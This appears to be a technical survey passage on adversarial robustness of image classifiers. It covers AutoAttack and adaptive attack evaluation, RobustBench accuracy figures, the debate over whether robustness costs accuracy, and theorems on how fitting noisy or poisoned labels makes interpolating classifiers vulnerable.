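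AutoAttack counts an image as an error if any of its four attacks succeeds. Combining the attacks matters even when their success rates are similar, because they may succeed on different images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under several attacks. The paper also tests the network with added modules, including CAS, which suppresses some internal channels, and the paper's own A3, which rescales internal activations. Epsilon is 8/255 throughout.

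| Evaluation | Network alone | With CAS | With A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 85.04% | 82.45% | 84.37% |
| FGSM | 56.96% | 56.81% | 62.43% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 50.02% | 58.66% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 48.93% | 57.01% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 48.19% | 50.20% | 52.33% |
| Worst result per image from the rows above | 46.05% | 46.97% | 51.04% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 43.40% | 47.28% |

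For the network alone, combining the attacks image by image lowers the accuracy to 46.05%, about 1.5 points lower than under the strongest single attack. The measured effect of the modules also depends on the attack. CAS appears to raise robust accuracy by 0.9 points under 20-step PGD but lowers it by 0.9 points under AutoAttack. A3 raises it by 9.5 points under PGD and by 3.0 points under AutoAttack.

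Mehouachi and Jabari report a similar discrepancy for their own fast training method, whose accuracy averaged 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The two averages may come from different networks, since standard accuracy was 81.67% in the PGD results and 79.81% in the AutoAttack results. Differences in training could therefore account for part of the gap of nearly nine points.

They also report results for the same networks under both attacks. The accuracy of SSAT, a method that trains on one-step attacks, fell from 51.46% under 50-step PGD to 38.33% under AutoAttack, while that of ordinary PGD training fell only from 46.31% to 44.33%. SSAT is therefore about five points ahead when tested with PGD but six points behind when tested with AutoAttack. The ranking changes because the amount by which PGD overestimates robustness depends on the training method.

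Croce and colleagues note that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robust accuracies in a large set of published defences. In the RobustBench ranking for l-infinity perturbations of CIFAR-10, TRADES has a robust accuracy of 53.08%, down from 56.6% under PGD in 2019, and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%, down from 47.0%. Both drops are fairly small. Four other published defences in the same ranking have robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%.

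### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence may happen to contain something that a fixed test handles badly. An adaptive attack starts from the details of the defence and tries to get around them. The evaluation checklist by Carlini and colleagues, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), includes using adaptive attacks, using a diverse set of attacks, and checking that each attack has converged.

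RobustBench excludes defences that use random steps or optimisation loops when the network computes an answer, because these often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. It also accepts results from outside evaluators, and lists a "best known" robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure.

Even with these restrictions, the two figures can differ enough to reverse a conclusion. MeanSparse is an operation added to a trained network to remove small variations in its internal values around their mean. Adding it to the leading CIFAR-100 network apparently raised robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%. But where the operation flattens a variation, it also removes the slope that an attack needs.

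The adapted attack used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real network forwards but computes the gradient as if a smooth function replaced the operation that is hard to differentiate. For the rounding defence described earlier, the attacker could compute the gradient as if rounding left each value unchanged. According to RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced the MeanSparse network's robust accuracy to 42.25%, while the best known figure for the original network is 42.66%. MeanSparse's apparent gain of 2.1 points was therefore a loss of 0.4 points under the adapted attack.

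An older defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest internal values and sets the others to zero, a step that is not differentiable. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained version with 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and 7.40% when two of the same attacks were run for longer with more restarts. An adaptive attack on a different network with this defence reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adaptive attacks take work and skill, so a "best known" figure also reflects how hard people have tried to break the model.

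### Splitting the adversarial error

Zhang and colleagues define boundary error as the part of adversarial error that comes from images the model classifies correctly before they are perturbed. It equals standard accuracy minus robust accuracy, so readers can calculate it from published accuracies.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the accuracy cost of robustness, names a MeanSparse network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Out of 10,000 test images, the network misclassifies 640 without any attack, a standard error of 6.4%. AutoAttack makes it misclassify another 1,832, a boundary error of 18.3%, and it still classifies the remaining 7,528 correctly. The adversarial error is the sum of the standard and boundary errors, 24.7%.

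However, RobustBench's best known robust accuracy for this network is 73.10%, again because of Auto-PGD with BPDA. The network that MeanSparse was added to leads on that measure, with 73.71%. The ranking has no entries later than 2024. The table splits the error for these and three other entries in the CIFAR-10 ranking, with epsilon at 8/255.

| Network | Evidence | Standard error | Boundary error | Adversarial error |
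|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | AutoAttack | 6.40% | 18.32% | 24.72% |
| MeanSparse | Best known attack | 6.40% | 20.50% | 26.90% |
| Same network without MeanSparse | Best known attack | 6.32% | 19.97% | 26.29% |
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD training | Best known attack | 12.86% | 43.10% | 55.96% |
| Five-layer network with certificates | Best known attack | 55.27% | 12.09% | 67.36% |
| Ordinarily trained network | Best known attack | 5.22% | 94.78% | 100.00% |

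The current leader's adversarial error is about 30 percentage points lower than that of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Roughly 23 of those points come from lower boundary error and 6.5 from lower standard error. Part of the improvement reflects larger networks and more training data, including an additional 300 million synthetic images for the leader.

Boundary error can be misleading on its own. The five-layer network has the lowest value in the table because it classifies so few images correctly, and a network that gave every image the same answer would have a boundary error of zero. Dividing boundary error by standard accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that an attack can make the network misclassify. This share is 21% for the leader, 27% for the five-layer network and 49% for the PGD-trained network.

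### The accuracy cost in VanillaBench

The ordinarily trained network in the table has a slightly lower standard error than the leading robust one, despite being smaller and using no synthetic images. Papers on robustness rarely make such comparisons and usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust models. VanillaBench compares all 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings with ordinarily trained ("vanilla") models. The rankings cover CIFAR-10 with l-infinity and l-2 budgets, CIFAR-100, and ImageNet with an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

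For each robust model, Bunzel subtracts the standard accuracy of a vanilla reference model from that of the robust model, so a negative gap means that the robust model is less accurate. When the reference is the best vanilla model on record, the mean gap ranges from −7.7 points for CIFAR-10 with the l-2 budget to −29.5 for CIFAR-100. These gaps combine the effect of robust training with the effect of differences in architecture. Bunzel therefore also compares each robust model with a vanilla model of the same architecture, or with a proxy of a related architecture if no accuracy has been published for the same one.

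| Ranking | Robust models | Mean gap, proxies included | Mean gap, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | −7.59 (96 matches) | −7.92 (41 matches) |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 0.5 | 20 | −3.50 (20 matches) | −4.04 (9 matches) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | −17.47 (38 matches) | −13.96 (10 matches) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 (30 matches) | −8.52 (30 matches) |

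Proxies make up 94 of the 184 matches. They hardly change the average apparent loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they add 3.5 points to it on CIFAR-100. They can also make a robust model look better than it is. The very large WideResNet-70-16 has no published vanilla accuracy, so Bunzel assigns it the 95.34% of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. This is below the 96.0% of WideResNet-28-10, which is also smaller than WideResNet-70-16. As a result, one robust l-2 model with the WideResNet-70-16 architecture appears 0.17 points more accurate than its vanilla equivalent. Among exact matches on CIFAR-10, every robust model is less accurate than its reference.

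The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, even when the architecture is the same. The vanilla accuracies come from published papers and model collections with different training recipes, and many of the robust models used extra images. If those images improved standard accuracy, robust training on equal data could lower it by more than the gap in the table.

Several figure captions in VanillaBench contradict its tables. One caption gives the standard accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model as 64% or less, but the tables give a mean of 87.49%, and RobustBench lists many models above 90%. Another caption gives 93.58% as the ImageNet reference, but the best model in the tables reaches only 91.00%. The tables are the safer source because they agree with RobustBench where the two overlap.

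### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

These gaps show how much current robust training methods increase standard test error. Whether every possible method must increase it is a separate, older dispute, with proofs on both sides.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data on which a robust classifier must lose some standard accuracy. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean m·y and standard deviation 1, where m is small. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but if m = 3/√d, the sign of the average of all d weak features matches the label 99.87% of the time.

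An adversary with an l-infinity budget of 2m can shift every weak feature's mean from m·y to −m·y. The accuracy of a classifier that averages the weak features then drops to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right with probability p with or without an attack, as long as the budget is less than 1. If p is 95%, its standard accuracy is almost five points lower than the averaging classifier's, but its robust accuracy is also 95%.

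The theorem states that if p is at least one half, any classifier on these data with standard error s has robust accuracy of at most s·p/(1 − p) under this adversary. With p at 95% and a standard error of 1%, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%. This is because an attacked input with label y whose strong feature matches its label looks exactly like an unaltered input with label −y whose strong feature does not match. A classifier that gets the attacked input right must get the unaltered one wrong, and such attacked inputs are p/(1 − p) times as common as such unaltered ones.

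Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their alternating strips. Both constructions place inputs with different labels within the adversary's perturbation budget of each other. But in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that real images with different labels were more than twice the usual budget apart in four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10.

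If that separation holds for all possible images, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose any two images of different classes are more than 2·epsilon apart. A perturbed image is at most epsilon from its original, so it is more than epsilon from every image of another class. A classifier that chooses the class of the nearest possible image is therefore always correct, with or without an attack. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from how networks are trained and how well they generalise, and is not inherent in the data.

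The two sets of proofs are compatible because they assume different things about the data. The separation result seems more relevant to natural images, but it has limits. Separation was observed in finite datasets, and two unseen images from different classes might be closer together than any pair in those datasets. The existence of a good rule also doesn't guarantee that a network can learn it from 50,000 examples, since the nearest-image rule refers to every image that could occur. Separation also assumes correct labels, and a single mislabelled near-copy of another image is enough to break it.

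Results on RobustBench suggest that the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy is not fixed. With the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture, an entry from 2020 without extra data has 85.29% standard and 57.14% robust accuracy. An entry from 2023 with 50 million synthetic images and a newer training recipe improves both, to 93.25% and 70.69%. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a more accurate one, has 83.08% standard and 41.80% robust accuracy, while the leading single network has 75.22% and 42.66%. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off at current performance levels. Still, robust networks are almost always less accurate than comparable networks with standard training, and part of this gap may come from rare examples that adversarial training fails to learn.

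### What a fair test of corrupted data requires

Adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, which complicates any claim about corrupted data. Comparing a network trained adversarially on noisy labels with one trained ordinarily on clean labels would mix the effect of the training method with the effect of the noise. A fair test needs a control trained on clean data with the same architecture, training method, number of examples and amount of computation. If the experimenter removes bad examples instead of correcting them, they should also remove the same number of examples at random from the control's training data.

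Both networks also need several training runs, because a single run could be misleading. In Mehouachi and Jabari's same-network results for CIFAR-10, one method averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points.

The test labels must be correct even when the training labels are not. Suppose that there are two classes and that a network has a true standard error of 6% and a true adversarial error of 26%. On half of the images it misclassifies without an adversary, it gives the wrong answer whatever the adversary does. If a fifth of the test labels are then flipped at random, the measured standard error becomes 23.6% and the measured adversarial error 40.2%. The boundary error, which is the difference between the two, appears to shrink from 20 points to 16.6, although the network hasn't changed. The natural label error rate of about half a percent in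 the CIFAR-10 test set matters much less. The validation labels used to choose when to stop training should also be correct, since noisy ones can lead to choosing a different version of the network.

Both networks must be tested with the same perturbation budget and norm, and any adversarial training must use that budget too. The attack should be at least as strong as AutoAttack, with an adapted attack if the training method or the corruption might mask gradients. Otherwise, as with SSAT and ordinary PGD training, a difference between two networks may only reflect how well the attack works on each. A small test set also makes the comparison less precise. On the 1,024 images that some studies use with AutoAttack, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

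Experimenters should report both standard and adversarial error. Suppose clean training gives 6% standard error and 26% adversarial error, a boundary error of 20 points. If noisy labels raise these errors to 16% and 36%, the boundary error is unchanged, and the whole increase in adversarial error could come from ordinary mistakes. If the noisy labels instead raise the errors to 7% and 46%, the boundary error almost doubles to 39 points, but a standard test would show hardly any damage.

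## Theorems on any classifier that fits wrong labels

A classifier can fit every wrong label in its training set and have a standard error of zero, yet an adversary can make it misclassify every test input. Several theorems establish this for interpolating classifiers of any kind, however they are trained, because the argument depends only on how far apart the inputs are.

### The geometry of a memorised wrong label

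Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the true label is always "cat". The training set contains five examples with the wrong label "dog", at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A classifier that answers "dog" at those five numbers and "cat" everywhere else fits the training data perfectly. Its standard error is zero, because a new input has no chance of landing exactly on one of the five numbers. But every input is within 0.1 of one of them. An adversary who can shift inputs by up to epsilon = 0.1 can therefore always get the answer "dog", so the adversarial error is 100%.

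No other interpolating classifier is less vulnerable on these data, since all of them must label the same five points "dog". A classifier that labeled a small interval around each point "dog" would be just as vulnerable and would also have some standard error.

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) gave an early general result of this kind for consistent classifiers, whose standard error approaches the best possible value as the training set grows. A small "basin of attraction" surrounds each mislabelled example, and the classifier is wrong inside it. If any labels are wrong at random, these basins eventually reach every open region of the data, however small, even though they take up hardly any probability. Similarly, a regression curve that passes through noisy points may approach the true curve on average, but in general its worst-case error cannot shrink to zero.

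This result describes what happens as the training set grows without bound. It does not give the number of examples at which a particular budget becomes dangerous.

### A theorem for single-class balls

Sanyal and colleagues proved a version with an explicit sample size. A ball of radius r is the set of all points within distance r of a centre, in whichever norm measures the perturbation. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

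- Every input x has one true label c(x), so label noise is the only source of wrong labels.
- There are n balls of radius r that together have probability at least c1, and each has probability at least c2/n, where c1 ≥ c2 > 0.
- All inputs in the same ball have the same true label.
- The training set consists of m independent draws with uniform label noise at rate eta.
- The classifier fits every training label, including the flipped ones.

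Choose a small failure probability delta. The theorem states that if

m ≥ (n / (eta · c2)) · log(n / delta),

where log is the natural logarithm, then with probability at least 1 − delta every classifier that fits the training set has an adversarial error of at least c1 at a budget of 2r.

The proof takes four steps:

1. A single draw lands in a given ball with probability at least c2/n. The noise acts independently of where the draw lands, so the draw produces a mislabelled example in that ball with probability at least eta · c2/n.
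2. The probability that all m draws fail to do so is at most (1 − eta · c2/n)^m, which is at most exp(−eta · c2 · m/n). For the stated m, this is no more than delta/n.
3. The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. With n balls, the probability that any ball lacks a mislabelled example is therefore at most n · delta/n = delta.
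4. Otherwise, every ball contains a mislabelled example. Any two points in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so an adversary with a budget of 2r can move any test input in the ball onto that example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer. This works for every input in the balls, and together they have probability at least c1.

The perturbed input stays inside the ball, so the true label does not change. The classifier therefore gets the perturbed input wrong whether its answer is compared with the original label or with the perturbed input's true label. Sanyal and colleagues stated the theorem for two classes, but the proof needs only a wrong label in each ball, so it also works for more classes.

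Suppose there are ten balls with a probability of 0.1 each, so that c1 and c2 are both 1, and that eta is 0.01 and delta is 0.05. The formula then gives 1,000 · log(200), or about 5,300 training examples, about 53 of them with wrong labels. With probability at least 95%, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of 100% for perturbations of up to twice the ball radius.

The standard error can still be zero. Sanyal and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the true label everywhere except at the 53 mislabelled training examples. If no single point has positive probability, a new input almost never coincides with one of them. If balls of different classes are also more than 4r apart, a classifier that ignores the wrong labels and chooses the class of the nearest ball has an adversarial error of zero at the same budget. Fitting the wrong labels, which make up about 1% of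 the training labels, removes all of that robustness.

Adversarial error can be high well below the theorem's threshold. With 1,000 examples, about ten of them mislabelled, each ball has a 63% chance of containing a wrong label, so the average adversarial error is at least 63%. The threshold is higher because the theorem requires near-certainty that all ten balls contain a wrong label.

The guaranteed vulnerability depends more on the number of wrong labels than on their share of the training set. If eta falls from 1% to 0.1%, the required training set grows to about 53,000 examples, which again contain about 53 wrong labels. At a fixed noise rate, collecting more data makes the guaranteed vulnerability worse, because an interpolating classifier has to fit the new wrong labels too. More data usually has the opposite effect on standard error.

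The bound is strongest when the data form a few tight clusters. Sanyal and colleagues give the example of well-separated classes that each follow a Gaussian distribution cut off at radius r. For two equally common classes, with eta and delta as before, 738 examples are enough, and only about seven of them have wrong labels. But the budget in this example is as wide as a whole class. For data that are more spread out, a realistic budget requires small balls, and their number can become enormous.

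### Covering any distribution

The assumption that each ball contains only one class is hard to check for real data. Paleka and Sanyal removed it in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023.

Their theorem measures the size of a region by its covering number, the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain it. With a radius of 0.1, the interval from 0 to 1 has a covering number of five, because each ball is an interval of length 0.2. In the l-infinity norm, the balls for a unit square are squares with sides of 0.2, so the covering number is 25, and for a unit cube in d dimensions it is 5^d.

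Let C be any compact region of input space with positive probability P(C), and let N be its covering number for balls of radius epsilon/2. As Sanyal and Paleka state the theorem in a later abstract of the same title, if

m ≥ (8N / (P(C) · eta)) · log(2N / delta),

then with probability at least 1 − delta every interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of at least P(C)/4. The noise is again uniform.

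A proof can follow the same plan as before, with two extra steps to deal with balls that have little probability or contain both classes. Cover C with N balls and assign each point of C to one ball that contains it, which divides C into at most N disjoint pieces. Discard every piece with probability below P(C)/(2N). The discarded pieces have total probability at most P(C)/2, so the remaining pieces have total probability at least P(C)/2.

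In each remaining piece, one of the two true classes has at least half of the piece's probability, and so at least P(C)/(4N). By the union bound, the training set is very likely to contain a mislabelled example of that class in every remaining piece. Every input of that class in the piece is within epsilon of this example, so the adversary can reach it from any of them. Across all remaining pieces, these inputs have at least half of the remaining probability, and so at least P(C)/4.

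The theorem therefore applies to any distribution, including one whose classes intermingle, and the balls don't need to have similar probabilities. This generality weakens the bound. In the example with ten equal single-class balls, the new theorem requires about 48,000 training examples instead of 5,300 and guarantees an adversarial error of 25% instead of 100%.

Since C can be any compact region, the theorem also applies to small training sets, which is why Sanyal and Paleka call the bound adaptive. With fewer examples, one can choose a smaller, denser region, which lowers the required m but also lowers the guaranteed error.

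*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* claims to prove the first theorem relating label noise to adversarial risk for any data distribution. Given the 2018 result on basins, it is best read as claiming the first such bound with an explicit sample size and error.

### Why the theorem says little about MNIST

For images, the required number of samples is impractically large. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem needs about 10^784 samples for MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.2, where 784 is the number of pixels in each image.

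The estimate is rough, but a more careful one leads to the same conclusion. In the l-infinity norm, a ball of radius 0.1 is a cube with sides of 0.2. Five of these sides span the range of one pixel, so covering all possible 784-pixel images takes 5^784 cubes, or about 10^548.

Real digits occupy only a tiny part of the set of all possible images, so choosing a smaller region C helps in principle. But if 1% of the 60,000 training labels are wrong and delta is 0.05, then even if C contains all the data, the theorem applies only if 12 balls of radius 0.1 can cover C. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, so two different images nearly always differ by most of the full range in at least one pixel. A ball of radius 0.1 will seldom contain more than one image, so 12 balls would cover practically none of the data.

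The same property of MNIST prevents the attack in the proof. An adversary who can change each pixel by at most 0.2 cannot turn a test digit into a mislabelled training digit that differs from it by nearly 1 in some pixel. If wrong labels make a network more vulnerable on MNIST, the network must also give wrong answers at some distance from the mislabelled images, and whether it does depends on the learning algorithm. Sanyal and colleagues note that classifiers in practice are much more vulnerable than memorised wrong labels alone would make them.

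### The sphere construction

Paleka and Sanyal used data on a high-dimensional sphere to show that, without assumptions about the learning algorithm, no proof can avoid requiring a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and, for simplicity, all have the same true label. Consider the classifier that errs only at the mislabelled training examples. An adversary can succeed only from inputs within epsilon of one of these examples. These inputs form a cap around each example, so the adversarial error is at most the number of wrong labels times the share of the surface that one cap covers.

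In three dimensions a cap can cover a fair part of the sphere, but in high dimensions it covers almost nothing unless epsilon is very large. Two random points on a sphere in 784 dimensions are nearly always about 1.41 apart, because their directions are almost at right angles. Even when epsilon is 1, the sphere's radius, a cap covers less than 10^−49 of the surface, so an adversarial error of 25% would require more than 10^48 wrong labels. Because this classifier fits all the noisy data, no theorem that applies to every interpolating classifier can guarantee an error of 25% with fewer wrong labels.

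Paleka and Sanyal describe their result as almost tight without assumptions about inductive bias, meaning a learning algorithm's preference for some classifiers over others that fit the data equally well. This description is more accurate for the exponential growth than for the actual numbers. In the example with 784 dimensions and epsilon = 1, about 10^51 random wrong labels would make nearly the whole sphere vulnerable, or 10^53 training examples at a noise rate of 1%. The theorem requires more than 10^235 examples, mainly because it covers the sphere with balls of radius epsilon/2 rather than epsilon, which takes far more balls. A sharper theorem could reduce this gap, but the required number of examples would still be impossible to collect.

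### Random noise compared with a poisoner

Paleka and Sanyal proved that a poisoner who chooses which labels to flip has only a limited advantage over random noise in causing the vulnerability that comes from memorised labels. If the poisoner flips l labels, uniform noise that flips on the order of l · log(l) labels causes nearly as much adversarial error, provided that the adversary attacking the finished classifier has twice the perturbation budget.

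Their explanation is that a mislabeled training example does much harm only if many test inputs lie near it. Training examples also tend to fall where inputs are common, so random noise will probably flip a label there too. The poisoner gains little by mislabeling a remote example, since few test inputs are close enough for an adversary to exploit it.

The ten-ball example shows where the logarithm comes from. A poisoner needs ten wrong labels, one in each ball. Random noise sometimes flips a label in a ball that already contains a wrong one, so it takes about 29 wrong labels on average to reach all ten balls, and about 53 to reach them with 95% probability. With more balls, the last few take longer to reach, and the ratio of the average number of random wrong labels to the poisoner's number grows with the logarithm of the number of balls.

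The budget doubles because a randomly mislabelled example may lie near the edge of the ball, up to 2r from inputs on the opposite side. A poisoner can choose an example near the centre, within about r of every input in the ball.

The theorem's doubling of the budget makes a large difference in high dimensions. On the 784-dimensional sphere, a single wrong label exposes less than 10^−143 of the inputs to an adversary with a budget of 0.7, but about 29% of them to an adversary with a budget of 1.4. For data of this kind, the theorem therefore allows a huge difference between poisoning and random noise at the same budget.

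The formal theorem also compares a proxy for adversarial error, because the true value depends on how the classifier behaves away from the mislabelled examples. The theorem does not rule out that a carefully chosen set of wrong labels could cause a real network to make mistakes over a much wider area.

Still, Sanyal and Paleka call the result surprising, since other work has often found poisoning far more harmful than random noise. The abstract of *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* describes poisoning and random noise as nearly equally harmful at the same noise rate, but this is true only up to the logarithmic factor and the doubled budget.

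### Wrong labels among rare examples

Noise that affects only rare kinds of input can do much less damage than uniform noise. Many datasets have a long tail, in which a few types of example are common and many others are rare. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a long-tailed distribution on which uniform noise forces an adversarial error of at least 1/8. With noise at the same overall rate but only in the tail, the error can be on the order of A/B, where A is the number of common groups and B is the much larger number of rare ones.

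Suppose that 10 large groups share half of the probability equally, and a million small groups share the other half equally. Suppose also that an adversary can move between any two members of the same group, but the groups are too far apart for it to move from one to another. With eta at 0.01 and delta at 0.05, the covering theorem applies to the large groups once the training set has about 96,000 examples, of which around 960 have wrong labels. The large groups have a total probability of one half, and the bound is a quarter of that, or 1/8. If each large group contains only one class, the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues raises the bound to 1/2.

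If all 960 wrong labels are instead in the small groups, the share of wrong labels is still 1% overall, but about 2% in the tail and zero elsewhere. Each wrong label exposes at most one small group, which has a probability of one in two million. For a classifier that errs only at the mislabelled examples, the adversarial error is therefore at most 960 divided by two million, or about 0.05%. Like the A/B estimate, this example leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor, but the error still falls in inverse proportion to the number of small groups.

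Human mistakes seem to resemble the second case more than the first. Paleka and Sanyal argue that annotators' errors concentrate on unusual examples, and that fitting these errors is less harmful than fitting uniform noise. They also tested this comparison on CIFAR-10 images with human labels. Rare groups can still be seriously vulnerable when the average adversarial error is low, because an adversary can attack every member of a group that contains a wrong label.

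## Theorems on particular models and learning algorithms

The covering-number theorem needs an impossibly large number of images because it applies to every interpolating classifier, including one that errs only at the mislabelled examples themselves. A neural network cannot do this, because its scores vary continuously and so a wrong answer at one point extends at least a little way around it. A theorem about a particular model or training method can use what the model does between the training examples, and may therefore apply to much smaller datasets. In the known results, some models become vulnerable after fitting a handful of wrong labels, while others fit every wrong label and stay robust.

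### T-shaped decision regions

*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* gives a two-dimensional example in which the harm from a wrong label depends on the class of models. The inputs lie on a horizontal line segment in the plane. The true label is 0 on the left half and 1 on the right half, with a gap around the midpoint. The label noise is uniform, and the number of training examples is proportional to 1/eta, where eta is the noise rate, so the average number of wrong labels doesn't depend on eta.

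One class of classifiers follows the true labels everywhere except at the mislabelled points, so each wrong label lets an adversary change the answer only on an interval of length 2·epsilon. In the other class, the region labelled 1 is a union of T shapes. Each T has a thin stem through a mislabelled point and a bar above the line that extends a distance g to each side, where g is larger than epsilon. The adversary can change the answer for any input below the bar by moving it straight up by less than epsilon, so each wrong label makes an interval of length 2g vulnerable.

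Suppose the segment is 100 units long, epsilon is 0.1, and the only wrong labels are five on the left half. The classifier with five isolated exceptions has an adversarial error of at most 1%. If the bars extend two units to each side and do not overlap, the T-shaped classifier has an adversarial error of at least 20%. Ordinary testing on the left half would not distinguish the two, since both err there only at the same five points.

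The theorem states that every T-shaped classifier that fits the data has an average adversarial error above some constant, while the best classifier in the other class has an error proportional to epsilon. In the proof, this constant is proportional to the width of the bars, so the harm is large only if the bars are wide.

Paleka and Sanyal suspected that neural networks do have wide bars, because they behave more smoothly away from the data. They tested this on 50 points in three dimensions, where the true label depended only on the first coordinate and the third hardly varied. After flipping 10% of the labels, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units until it fitted them all. In the plane where the third coordinate is zero, the wrong labels exposed only small discs of radius 0.04. But the network gave nearly every point 0.04 above that plane one label and nearly every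 point 0.04 below it the other, so an adversary could change the answer almost anywhere. The evidence is plots from three small runs, which show that the mechanism can occur in a network but not how common it is.

### A robust rule that cannot fit the noise

Both hypothesis classes in the T-shaped example fit the wrong labels. In an earlier construction by Sanyal and colleagues, the robust rule does not fit them because no rule in its class can.

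Each input lies within 1/4 of a whole number between 1 and 2^n − 1, and only on the order of n of these numbers appear in the data. The true label depends on a hidden set of binary digits of the nearest whole number. It is 1 if an odd number of those digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the hidden digits are those worth 1 and 4, the number 6 (110 in binary) has label 1 and the number 5 (101) has label 0.

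A parity rule rounds the input and gives the same label to everything that rounds to the same number, so it cannot fit one wrong label among correctly labelled neighbours. If eta is below one half and there are enough examples, a majority vote around each number recovers its true label. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, then finds the hidden digits. The parity rule with the lowest training error has zero standard error and zero adversarial error at any budget below 1/4.

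A union-of-intervals classifier assigns label 1 inside a chosen set of intervals and 0 outside them. It can fit each wrong label separately and still have zero standard error. But every such classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least 10%.

Up to a constant, the required sample size is the larger of

n · log(n/delta) · ((1 − eta)/(1 − 2·eta)² + 1) and (n/(eta · epsilon²)) · log(n/(epsilon · delta)),

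where delta is the failure probability. This grows only slightly faster than n, although the whole numbers go up to 2^n. The parity rule needs more data as the noise approaches 50%, where a majority vote becomes unreliable: the factor containing eta is about 2.4 at 10% noise and 56 at 45%. The bound for interval classifiers needs more data when noise is rare or the budget is small.

Fitting the noise causes the vulnerability here. Sanyal and colleagues point out that any classifier with no training error is vulnerable on these data. The parity class avoids the problem because it already contains the right way to group inputs, and nobody knows the equivalent for photographs. A related theorem in the same paper shows that representation can matter even with clean labels, but the guaranteed effect is tiny. Linear classifiers that fit the data have an adversarial error of at least 0.05% at perturbation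 budgets where a parity rule has none.

### Regression in one dimension

The effect of fitting noise is easier to calculate when the model predicts a number. Suppose that the true value is the same everywhere and that two training points 0.01 apart have noisy values that differ by 0.5. Any function that passes through both has an average slope of 50 between them. If the function is a straight line, a shift of 0.005 changes the output by 0.25. For any other curve, the value midway differs from the value at at least one end by 0.25 or more, so a shift of 0.005 can still change the output by that much. If the data are twice as dense, the same difference in values occurs over half the distance, and the average slope doubles to 100.

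In regression theorems, the standard risk is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true function. The adversarial risk uses the largest squared difference between the prediction at a perturbed input and the true value at the original input. Unlike an error rate, this risk can grow without limit.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, calculated the best adversarial risk that any interpolating method can achieve. They assume that the inputs are spread over a d-dimensional unit cube, with a density that is bounded above and never close to zero. The noise is Gaussian, and the true function has smoothness beta, which is roughly the number of well-behaved derivatives. The predictor must come within a chosen tolerance of every training value, and a tolerance of zero means exact interpolation. For the hardest function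 of this smoothness, the lowest possible adversarial risk is, up to constants,

epsilon^(2·min(1, beta)) + n^(−2·beta/(2·beta + d)) + E[ max of (|noise| − tolerance)₊² ]

The maximum is over the training points within epsilon of the test input, and the subscript + replaces negative numbers with zero before squaring. The power of epsilon reflects how much the true function can change within a distance of epsilon, and the power of n is the usual error of learning from n examples. A method that does not have to fit the noise has only these two sources of error. The expectation is the extra error from interpolation, which arises because an adversary can move the input onto the noisiest training point within epsilon.

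For predictors that fit the training data exactly, or to within a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation, this extra error depends on n·epsilon^d, which is roughly the number of training points within reach of a perturbation. The extra error is proportional to that number while the number is small, and stops shrinking once the number is around one. When the number exceeds a multiple of log(n), the extra error grows like the number's logarithm, and the predictor is less robust than one that always predicts zero. With epsilon fixed, more training data makes an interpolating predictor less robust.

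With 1,000 examples in one dimension, epsilon at 0.001, beta at 2 and a noise variance of 1, the power of epsilon is one millionth and the power of n is 0.004, leaving out constants. But about two training points lie within epsilon of a typical input, so exact interpolation adds more than 1 to the adversarial risk. It need not raise the standard risk by a comparable amount, since earlier work showed that exact interpolation can achieve the best standard rate.

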